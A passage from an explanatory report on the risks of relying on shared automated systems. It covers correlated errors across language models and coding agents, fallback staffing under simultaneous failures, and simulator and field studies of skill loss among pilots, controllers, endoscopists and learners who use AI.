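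The loss can be small, about 4% in one example with three candidates. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 from the algorithm and would have got 0.552 from its own staff. Kleinberg and Raghavan also construct cases where the shared algorithm turns a positive total value into a negative one. The harm disappears if the algorithm is much more accurate than people. It also disappears in the Plackett-Luce model, a standard way of describing noisy rankings, where it makes no difference whether the firms share a list. With 15 candidates and one particular kind of noise, a firm can gain by using its rival's list.

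Later work has mostly narrowed the claim. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a tight bound on the loss in a related hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there, but leaves open how large the loss could be in other models of monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a 2024 result by Peng and Garg that a shared algorithm helps applicants find workable matches but makes outcomes more variable for those most at risk. According to *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), varied algorithms outperform a single shared one only if the shared one is about as good as each of them. A vendor could also bundle the varied algorithms into one product, which would do at least as well. Bundling addresses the concern about accuracy, but if the vendor's servers go down, every user still loses access to all the algorithms at once.

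The hiring result also depends on rivalry, because two firms cannot hire the same person. Drivers who all take the same recommended detour compete in a similar way for road space. Two railways that each need to set a safe route are not competing, so a more accurate shared system means fewer errors for both.

Sharing can still hurt such users if harm grows faster than the number who fail at once. If 100 operators have separate systems that each fail on one day in 1,000, moving them all to a shared system that fails on one day in 2,000 halves the average number of failures. With separate systems, three or more operators would fail on the same day about once in 18 years. With the shared one, all 100 would fail together about every five and a half years. If neighbours can cover for one or two failed operators but not for a hundred, the separate systems serve the public better, even though each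 one fails more often.

### Whether different language models make different mistakes

An organisation that relies on a language model can hire a second supplier. This helps if the first supplier has an outage, provided the two do not depend on the same data centres. It protects against wrong answers only to the extent that the two models get different questions wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models make the same mistakes, using the published answers of several hundred models. In one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company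 agreed somewhat more. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two written answers in 400 cases where the right choice was known. They measured how strongly the judges' errors correlate, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), and converted the result into an equivalent number of independent judges:

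$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ̄ is the average correlation between their errors.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
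| Five small open models and six leading ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Three leading models from three companies provided little more independent information than one. Across all six leading models, the average correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models, so using different suppliers did not measurably reduce the correlation.

These figures can be converted to the beta factor used for valves and gas detectors. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors correlate at 0.56, the second is wrong in about 60% of the cases that the first gets wrong. If their errors were independent, that share would be 8%. This corresponds to a β of nearly 0.6. Checking a maintenance schedule is very different from judging written answers, and the number would differ there, but a buyer who assumes a β of 0.1 for two language models has no evidence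 for it.

Other tests give mixed results on how much it helps to use models from different families. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of 17 models that answer questions about images, reports correlations of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from another family shared no fewer errors. Majority voting can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%, because models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

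Separately written programs tend to share failures, but combining them can still reduce errors. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-launch program separately, and the programs failed together far more often than chance allowed. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Across a million test cases, two or more of the 48 programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected if failures were independent. The agents often failed on the same hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, a problem that switching suppliers cannot fix. Yet having three programs vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) estimated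 that voting gave about 43% of the benefit it would give if failures were independent, and under 30% when all the versions came from one model.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that such correlations may show only that some questions are hard for everyone. When they allowed for difficulty in one of the datasets Kim and colleagues used, most of the excess agreement vanished, and some of it reversed. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot shared by all of them would look like a hard question. They say they cannot tell which explanation is right. Hossain and colleagues estimated difficulty from the small open models instead, and the correlation among the leading models barely changed.

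Two models that fail on the same case leave the service without an answer, whatever the reason, so the dispute matters less to someone planning a backup than it might seem. The reason does affect what to buy next. If the cases are simply hard, no other model will help much, but if the models share a blind spot, the service needs a different kind of checker. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the small open models shared few errors with the leading ones (a correlation of 0.07) but were wrong a third of the time.

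### Machines that stop and machines that carry on wrongly

When a fault turns a railway signal red, the driver stops and calls the signaller, so the fault starts the backup procedure. If an error gives no warning, the backup procedure starts only after someone notices the error.

Safety engineers deal with silent failures by testing. Hauge and colleagues counted failures that automatic checks miss and that staff typically find only during a test or when they need the equipment. If a valve fails silently once in 50 years on average and staff test it every year, a fault will go unnoticed for about six months on average, so the valve is unavailable roughly 1% of the time. Testing works here because anyone can see whether the valve has closed.

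Answers are harder to test. Suppose a help line gives 50,000 answers a day, one in 1,000 is wrong in the same way, and a team checks 100 a day at random. The team will take ten days on average to come across a wrong answer. By then, about 500 customers will have received one. This assumes that the checkers recognise the error, and they may have lost the expertise to do so.

Comparing two models catches errors only where the models disagree. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families agreed on a wrong answer to 6 of 198 difficult science questions, though to none of 530 mathematics questions. In one case, all four gave an energy per mole where the expected answer was per gram. The models' confidence may not help identify shared errors either. In a small exploratory test in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), when models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave the same wrong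 answer, both gave it with high confidence.

Designers can turn some silent errors into stops by making the machine shut down when its checks disagree. On a railway, this is usually an improvement, but it gives the people who run the fallback more work, possibly all at once.

### When every machine calls at once

An operator normally bases the number of fallback staff on the average number of requests for help. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 driverless vehicles produces 100 requests an hour, and each takes a person three minutes. This is enough work for five people. If eight are on duty and requests arrive at random, about five in six vehicles get help immediately, according to standard queueing formulas.

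If a single cause makes all 1,000 vehicles request help at the same moment, they create 3,000 minutes of work, which takes eight people more than six hours. This happens even though nobody has lost any skill and each request is as easy as it was the day before. Waymo had a similar problem in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights and many of its taxis sent requests for remote help at once.

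Larger fleets make the problem worse in one respect. Random requests even out as a fleet grows, so the operator can manage with fewer staff per vehicle. This works on ordinary days, when requests are independent, but it leaves fewer staff per vehicle when a shared failure triggers many requests at once.

The overload can also spread. Rausand describes cascading failures, in which a failed item shifts its load to its neighbours until they fail too. A stalled taxi blocks a lane, and the vehicles behind it also need help. Customers who cannot get through to one help line ring another. Staff under pressure may also approve requests less carefully, which adds errors to the delay.

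### The case for uniformity

The strongest reason to share a system is that it may be much better than the alternatives. Even in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own model, sharing is the better choice once the algorithm is far enough ahead of people. In Hossain and colleagues' test, voting among the three leading models scored 93.3%, compared with 91.5% for the larger mixed group, although the mixed group had nearly three times as much independent information. Adding weak systems for variety can cause more everyday errors than the shared errors it prevents.

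With a shared system, people also have to find a defect and work out the fix only once. When investigators find a defect in an aircraft type, the regulator can order the same fix for every aircraft of that type, and mechanics everywhere follow the same instructions. If each airline flew its own design, somebody would have to find and fix each design's defects separately. A controller or driver who knows a shared system can work on any line that has it, so more people can take over when the system fails, and they are easier to train.

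Rare faults also appear sooner in a large fleet. Suppose a design has a fault that appears on average once in 10 million flying hours. In a fleet of 5,000 aircraft of that design, each flying 3,000 hours a year, the fault would first appear after about eight months on average. If the airlines divided the same number of aircraft equally among ten designs, each with its own fault of this kind, each fault would take nearly seven years on average to appear, and engineers would have ten faults to find.

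This kind of learning works best for obvious faults. When a shared system is wrong without any obvious sign, every operator gets the same wrong result, so there is no discrepancy to prompt anyone to investigate.

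## Simulator tests and surveys of pilots and controllers

In aviation, researchers can directly measure how well people still do a job that a machine usually does. Simulators closely reproduce an airliner's cockpit, licensing rules set how accurately a pilot must fly, and an experimenter can switch off the automation in simulated bad weather without endangering anyone.

Cockpits have several layers of automation, and the experiments remove different ones. An autopilot moves the controls. A flight director calculates which way to steer and shows it on the pilot's screen, so a pilot who follows it is flying by hand but leaving the steering decisions to a computer. Flying on "raw data" means using only the basic instruments, without either system.

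### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The pilots flew for US airlines and were volunteers paid by the hour. They averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours.

The team first tested hand flying. Each pilot flew an arrival into Memphis, then an approach, then a missed approach (the climb away after abandoning a landing). The team counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude, or let the course needle reach the end of its scale. On the arrival, pilots flying on raw data missed 15% of their speed targets and 10% of their altitude targets, compared with 8% and 2% with the autopilot on. With so few pilots, that difference was not statistically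 significant. Oddly, they missed even more speed targets (23%) when they flew by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on. Casner and colleagues suspect a problem with the automatic throttle, or with pilots' understanding of it, when the autopilot is off.

Pilots did worst on the missed approach, where they failed to meet 38% of the speed targets in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 6% in the other. The researchers judged that the pilots' skills in scanning the instruments and handling the controls were somewhat rusty but largely intact.

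The pilots did worse at navigation. The experimenters took away the flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft from one waypoint to the next, and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons as airline crews once did. All 16 had learned this thoroughly in training, but none still practised it. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly. But four never began a descent they had just read aloud from the chart, and six flew the wrong heading after the missed approach. Three went below the minimum altitude. Seven misjudged the point where they had to abandon the landing by two nautical miles or more. Only one pilot completed all three phases without such an error. The others mostly still knew how to work the equipment but lost track of where they were and what came next.

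The experimenters also introduced three instrument faults, after disabling the system that normally warns of such faults. The pilots nearly always remarked that something was wrong, but they often failed to act on it. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots commented, but 12 still followed it more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. The five pilots who had not compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit were all among those 12. When every airspeed reading was false, as happened to the crew of Air France 447 in 2009, 15 of the 16 followed the false reading until the control column shook to warn of a stall. Half the pilots set off that warning at least four times.

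Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, explained the split to Inside Science in *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014). Well-learned hand-eye skills stay with people, much like riding a bicycle, whereas a pilot without a map display has to build a mental picture of the aircraft's position and keep updating it. A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer supports him. They trained pilots to proficiency and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills had held up well, but their memory for procedures had deteriorated significantly. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) still cites research from the 1970s for this distinction between hand-eye and mental skills.

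Part of the gap between manual and cognitive skills in the 747 results may come from a difference in practice. Eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off to stay sharp, so they had some practice at flying by hand, but they had none at navigating by beacons.

The set-up also made the faults harder to handle than they would be on most flights, because the copilot was working for the experimenters and had been told not to point out anything odd or suggest solutions. On a real flight, a second pilot might well have noticed that the two altimeters disagreed.

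Casner and colleagues suspected that pilots lose these thinking skills when they stop following what the computer is doing. About every two minutes, they asked each pilot whether they were thinking about the flight or something else. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). With 16 pilots, a measured correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8. A simpler explanation for the link is that inattentive people make more mistakes on the day, whether or not they have lost any skill. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better with the faults than those who said they didn't. Casner and colleagues suggest that such practice may cover only a few familiar failures.

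### Long-haul and short-haul crews

In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann found clearer signs of weakness in hand-flying itself. They had 126 pilots from a European airline fly a simulated approach to Munich on raw data. The airline's rostering department picked the pilots at random, which matters because confident pilots are more likely to volunteer for a test of their flying. The autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown, in gusty wind and light rain, with cloud down to 270 feet.

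Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, analysed the same flights further and described the four groups.

| Group | Pilots | Average age | Average flying hours | Landings flown in the past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers (Airbus A320) | 39 | 30 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains (Airbus A320) | 30 | 43 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers (Airbus A340) | 28 | 36 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
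| Long-haul captains (Airbus A340) | 29 | 50 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

Long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots, and a pilot's fleet predicted precision better than any other variable. Recent practice mattered more than total flying hours or time since flight school. Age can't easily explain the gap, since the short-haul captains were on average older than the long-haul first officers and had left flight school about six years earlier.

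The type of aircraft might explain some of it. Each pilot flew a simulator of their own aircraft type, and the A340 weighs more than four times as much as the A320. Haslbeck and colleagues reply that Airbus designed the two to handle alike, which is a fair point but doesn't rule the explanation out.

The full title of the 2016 paper names flight deck automation as the cause, which goes slightly beyond what the comparison supports. Short-haul crews use autopilots too. The clearest difference between the groups is that short-haul pilots land about five times as often, and long-haul pilots would land rarely even if they flew the whole cruise by hand. The study most directly measured the effect of seldom practising an approach.

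*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. It was apparently part of the same project, so the two results are not independent. The pilots flew the approach at the end of a 45-minute night scenario, after one abandoned approach. Licensing rules allowed a deviation of one dot on the instrument's scale, which seven of the captains and two of the first officers exceeded at some point.

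A gap of seven to two between groups of that size would arise by chance about one time in fourteen, so the count of failures alone is weak evidence. The average deviations are much stronger evidence, because the captains' typical error was more than twice that of the first officers, both sideways and vertically.

Some of the difference may be a matter of choice. In the 2018 analysis, Haslbeck and colleagues separated pilots who kept correcting small errors from pilots who held a steady path slightly to one side of the ideal one. Holding a steady offset was more common in the long-haul fleet (47% against 35% for sideways control). It saves effort, which may be sensible after a night flight if the pilot stays within the limits.

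Earlier experiments had similar results. According to Haslbeck and Kirchner's summary, Veillette found in 1995 that airline pilots used to automated cockpits strayed further from the ideal path than pilots who weren't. In 2009, Ebbatson found that flying in the previous few weeks affected performance more than total career flight hours.

### Thirty pilots and a certification standard

Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), by airline captain Michael Gillen, reported the worst grades. Thirty pilots from US airlines flew five basic manoeuvres on raw data, without a briefing, during their regular simulator training. An examiner graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5, where 4 was the standard for an airline transport pilot's licence.

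| Manoeuvre | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Take-off | 3.2 |
| Missed approach | 3.1 |
| Engine failure during take-off | 3.0 |
| Instrument approach | 3.0 |
| Holding pattern | 2.4 |

Every average was below 4. Yet when Gillen asked the pilots whether they could fly a take-off, an engine failure, an instrument approach and a missed approach on raw data alone, 53% strongly agreed and 47% somewhat agreed. He concluded that they had "a false sense of confidence".

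The conclusion is too strong for the questions he asked. A grade of 3 meant small deviations that the pilot promptly corrected. A pilot who said "I could fly this approach" and then got a 3 did fly it, though not to the licensing standard, which the question didn't mention. Nearly half the pilots only somewhat agreed, and 79% accepted that their basic instrument skills had declined. They seem to have known their skills were getting worse but underestimated by how much. A better way to test confidence would be to have pilots predict their own grade for each manoeuvre just before flying it.

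Gillen's survey also shows that questionnaire answers about "practice" can be ambiguous. Eighty percent of the pilots strongly agreed that they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet, and 79% agreed that they often practised basic instrument skills, but Gillen notes that it is unclear from the answers whether they did so on raw data. Among Casner's pilots, 11 of 16 at least sometimes flew without the autopilot, but only two also switched off the flight director, which shows pilots where to steer. Pilots can therefore honestly report flying by hand every day even if they hardly ever have to work out where to steer themselves.

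### Why the results differ

One team found that pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, another found them worse among long-haul crews, and the pilots Gillen tested fell below the licensing standard. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the standards the researchers used and in how recently the pilots had practised.

| Test | Recent practice | What counted as adequate | Result |
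|---|---|---|---|
| Casner and colleagues, hand-flying on raw data | 2 of 16 practised at least sometimes | Within 10 knots and 300 feet, needle short of full scale | Mostly adequate |
| Casner and colleagues, navigating by beacon | None | Each step of the charted procedure | 1 of 16 made no error |
| Haslbeck and colleagues, long-haul captains | 3.4 landings a month | Within one dot | 20 of 27 adequate |
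| Haslbeck and colleagues, short-haul first officers | 16.6 landings a month | Within one dot | 28 of 30 adequate |
| Flight Safety Foundation, five manoeuvres | Most said they practised often | Grade 4 of 5 from an examiner | Averages from 2.4 to 3.2 |

One dot is about half the instrument's full scale. A pilot who drifted one and a half dots off course would have passed Casner's test and failed Haslbeck's. Gillen's grades also depend on an examiner's judgement, and Haslbeck and colleagues warn that instructors often rate the same performance differently.

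Practice could also explain the differences between the five manoeuvres in Gillen's study, where the same pilots were graded on the same scale. They did best at the take-off, when they normally refer to the basic instruments, and worst at the holding pattern, which they almost never fly on raw data. But the holding pattern also demands the most thought, because the pilot has to work out how to join it and then time each leg. Its low grade therefore fits Casner's account as well, and the study can't distinguish the two explanations.

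The studies contradict each other on whether pilots of large aircraft, who land less often, perform differently from pilots of smaller ones. Gillen found no significant difference, but his groups of 12 and 18 pilots were too small to reliably detect anything but a very large one. Haslbeck's study is better evidence on this question because it had 126 pilots and used electronic measurements.

In all of these studies, the researchers inferred a decline by comparing groups of pilots, or one group with a standard, rather than by following the same pilots over time. The inference is reasonable, since every pilot had once met the licensing standard, but it doesn't give a rate of loss.

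The pilots in these studies also belonged to an earlier generation. Gillen published in 2010, and Haslbeck's experiments took place in 2011 and 2013. Casner's pilots had spent about a quarter of their careers, nearly 5,000 hours each, in aircraft without a flight management computer. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and the same concern applies here. Casner and colleagues say that their reassuring result on hand-flying assumes pilots mastered it at the start, and that reducing that training could invalidate the finding. A pilot who has flown with full automation since flight school might do worse.

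### What pilots and airlines report

Surveys can show why pilots don't practise, though they can't measure how well anyone flies. AIN's *Pilots Speak Out on Automation in EASA Survey* (2013) reports that 80% of 151 respondents to a European Aviation Safety Agency survey said basic manual and mental flying skills decline for lack of practice. Sixty-eight percent thought that when the automation reaches its limits and disconnects, the tasks left to the pilots could be beyond them. A survey on automation may attract people who already worry about it, so these percentages are a poor guide to pilots in general.

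Airline policy is part of the cause. AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency* cites a 2019 survey of pilots by the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body. Only 36% said their airline's policy supported unrestricted manual flying, and 92% wanted training to put more emphasis on sudden changes between automatic and manual flight.

A working group sponsored by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, has since found that training and guidance have not kept up with cockpit technology, according to Massy-Beresford and Broderick in *ICAO Study*. They report that this leaves many pilots too reliant on automation and "deficient in fundamental hand-flying skills." The group tested no pilots, so its work can't establish how many are deficient or by what standard.

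Sunjoo Advani, president of International Development of Technology, surveyed airlines around the world and presented the results at a training conference in 2025, in a talk developed with Kathy Abbott of the FAA. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) gives the sample as 23 airlines in one place and 22 in another. Heads of training, training managers and chief pilots answered for the airlines, and no line pilots took part. The article doesn't explain how Advani chose the airlines.

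Thirty percent of these managers, or about seven people, admitted they knew little about how well their pilots flew by hand. All the European airlines claimed to know. Advani doubted some of these claims because the airlines making them said the safety department monitored pilots, a job he thought might belong to the training department.

The written comments are more useful than the percentages. Airlines record data from every flight and flag unusual deviations, and respondents said that pilots avoid flying by hand because they don't want to be flagged. Many airlines discourage or prohibit manual flying with passengers on board. Less experienced pilots get less practice than experienced ones, even though they have more to learn.

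Halldale's word "crisis" is much stronger than this evidence supports. The two dozen managers surveyed can describe their airlines' habits, but without an earlier measurement, the survey can't show that skills are getting worse. Advani's most striking story is about only one person, a senior examiner who struggled to fly straight and level with the flight computers' assistance switched off, though Advani says he has seen similar cases.

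### Controllers

Cindy Hendrikse, who worked in air traffic services in Johannesburg before taking a doctorate in aviation law at the University of Cape Town, described her survey of air traffic controllers in an article for allAfrica in August 2026. The controllers came from South Africa, the United States, Canada, Europe, the UK, New Zealand and the United Arab Emirates. They reported complacency, overreliance on automated systems and fading manual skills, and said that their workload rose when the automation failed. The article doesn't give the number of respondents or explain how she recruited them, so readers can't judge how common these problems are.

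Hendrikse is particularly concerned that controllers may lose the experience needed for procedural control, which means using position reports and timing to keep aircraft apart without radar. If the findings about pilots also apply to controllers, she is right to single this out, because procedural control consists almost entirely of keeping a mental picture and working out what comes next, which Casner's pilots did badly. Researchers could test this inference from pilots to controllers by taking the automated tools away from controllers in a simulator and counting the conflicts they miss.

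Her respondents didn't trust AI to do their work, but none of them knew how their own operations already used it, so they couldn't prepare for its loss. Most also said that their automated systems didn't work properly together and that they relied on unofficial workarounds, some of which had reduced the separation between aircraft. A simulator test would probably miss these problems, because an experimenter sets up the equipment as its designers intended.

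### Which evidence to trust

Simulator tests are better evidence of skill than surveys, but their results don't apply directly to ordinary flights. A pilot who walks into a simulator knows that something will go wrong. Advani points out that a simulator is forgiving and lacks real weather, real traffic and much of the surprise. These differences make pilots look more capable than they might be on a dull night over the ocean. Casner's study used a silent copilot and disabled warnings, which made pilots look less capable, so his error rates could be too high or too low. Haslbeck's team did more to recreate an ordinary night's work. Their pilots came in uniform, on a normal duty roster, and had an uneventful flight before the trouble started.

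Flight recorders provide a third kind of evidence, from flights on which nobody has staged a fault. Advani reports that at one airline outside Europe, 25% to 30% of pilots began making large rudder inputs after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. Their landings were not necessarily bad. But recorders capture hand-flying only when pilots choose to do it, so if nervous pilots leave the autopilot on, the weakest pilots may hardly appear in the data.

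The finding most relevant to general-purpose AI is pilots' failure to keep track of a procedure once a computer has taken it over. An engineer who approves the steps proposed by an AI agent is in a similar position to a pilot watching the flight management computer. The comparison is imperfect because Casner's pilots had stopped practising beacon navigation altogether, while many people who use AI still do much of the same work themselves. But the pilots in Haslbeck and Kirchner's study had four simulator sessions a year, and few people who rely on AI for legal or engineering work have to show that they can manage without it. Their employers could test this by withdrawing the AI for a day and marking the work against a standard set beforehand.

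## Trials and field studies of people who work with AI

In the winter of 2021–22, four Polish clinics used an AI system during colonoscopies on some days and switched it off on others. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. Although it does only that one job, the doctors working without it were in much the same position as an engineer who loses an AI assistant for a day.

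### The Polish colonoscopy study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

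The study compares procedures before and after AI was introduced, and no clinic carried on without AI to serve as a control. After the introduction, the date determined whether a patient's doctor could use AI, so the assisted and unassisted procedures from those months can be compared with each other. But when the two periods are compared, the effect of AI can't be separated from the effects of anything else that changed that winter.

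Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting list, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that doctors may have found less because they were tired or hurried. But those numbers exclude screening procedures, so the doctors may have been no busier than before if diagnostic work merely replaced screening.

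A change in the patients is a more serious alternative explanation. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI was introduced. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas than women, which should have raised the detection rate. But the reason for referral was unknown for 37% of the patients, and people who come off a waiting list may differ in ways that age and sex don't capture.

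The procedures done with AI also suggest that something besides unaided skill had changed. In the same three months, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from the 28.4% they had found without it in the autumn. An earlier randomised trial had found that this device raises detection by about a fifth, which would have meant a rate of roughly 34% here. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been searching less carefully whether the AI was on or off. Budzyń and colleagues favour a third explanation, that trials have overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in their control groups had already got worse. The gap between 28.4% and 25.3% could also be due to chance.

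Much of the fall came from the five women among the doctors, whose rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change too small to distinguish from no change. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall fall would have been about two points instead of six. Doctors with unusually high rates in one period tend to have lower rates in the next, with or without AI, and Budzyń and colleagues mention this possibility for the two clinics that had the highest starting rates.

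Even if the fall is real, "skill loss" may be the wrong name for it. The doctors still did nearly half of their procedures without AI, so they were hardly out of practice, and Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. A change of habit is a more plausible explanation. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less over the image while the AI was on. Doctors who have learned to wait for the AI's marker may keep waiting for it when the AI is off.

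In a letter to the journal with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have moved their attention from spotting polyps to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. Nobody measured where the doctors' attention went. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure stayed the same, so the doctors may have missed mainly smaller growths. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe the study as hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to test whether the effect is real.

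### Norway and Japan

A trial in Norway has since tested the idea with more procedures. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its percentages can't be compared directly with the Polish ones.

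| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the AI. After it was removed, their odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before they had it, once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors. Their unadjusted detection rate was higher in this last phase than at the start, but the three doctors with the lowest starting rates did only 56 of the 476 procedures in that phase, which raised the average. The experienced doctors' detection rates hardly changed at any point.

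This is better evidence than the Polish study because each doctor served as their own control over a much longer period, but it doesn't refute the earlier finding. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Three of the inexperienced doctors did too few procedures in the last phase to show a change either way. The study could not have detected a loss confined to tiny polyps. The AI also never improved the experienced doctors' results, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill.

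Pedersen and colleagues offer another way to reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work was measured, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so the effect might fade once doctors stop using AI. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), makes this less convincing. It followed a hospital that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. For three years, doctors alternated between rooms with and without AI, much as the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without it, and their unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve.

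The Japanese study was large (53 doctors and 4,712 procedures, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026)), but it was not randomised. The researchers matched patients on their recorded characteristics, but doctors still found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients in the rooms without AI and 0.7% in the others. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team attributes this gap mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients. If the matching missed differences that large, it may have missed others that affected the trend in detection.

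*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked back at six endoscopists and found better quality measures in the later colonoscopies of those who had trained with AI. This suggests a gain, but six people are too few to settle the question.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) classes the Polish result as a "signal", a label for findings from single studies or designs open to confounding. That seems right. The review also reports firmer evidence of benefit. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI support in breast screening raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the reading workload by 44%. A hospital that gave up such a system to protect its staff's unaided skill would miss cancers in exchange for an uncertain gain.

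### Learning with a general-purpose model

Trials with general-purpose models have mostly tested whether people learn something new while an AI helps them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin report a trial conducted at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In the trial, 52 programmers, mostly junior, did tasks that required a Python library none of them knew. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

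Programmers who used the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for those who worked without it. Because the study was small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 30 points. The assistant users also finished only slightly faster, and that difference could be due to chance. A company that sells coding assistants has no obvious reason to want this result, which makes it a little more credible. But the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the assistant users would have caught up after a month of using the library at work.

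Bastani and colleagues ran a much larger trial, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. Pupils practised mathematics problems with an ordinary ChatGPT-style interface, with a version that gave hints but withheld the answer, or with only their notes and textbook. They then sat an exam without any of these. According to Yao's summary in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), practice grades rose by 48% with the ordinary interface, but exam grades fell by 17%.

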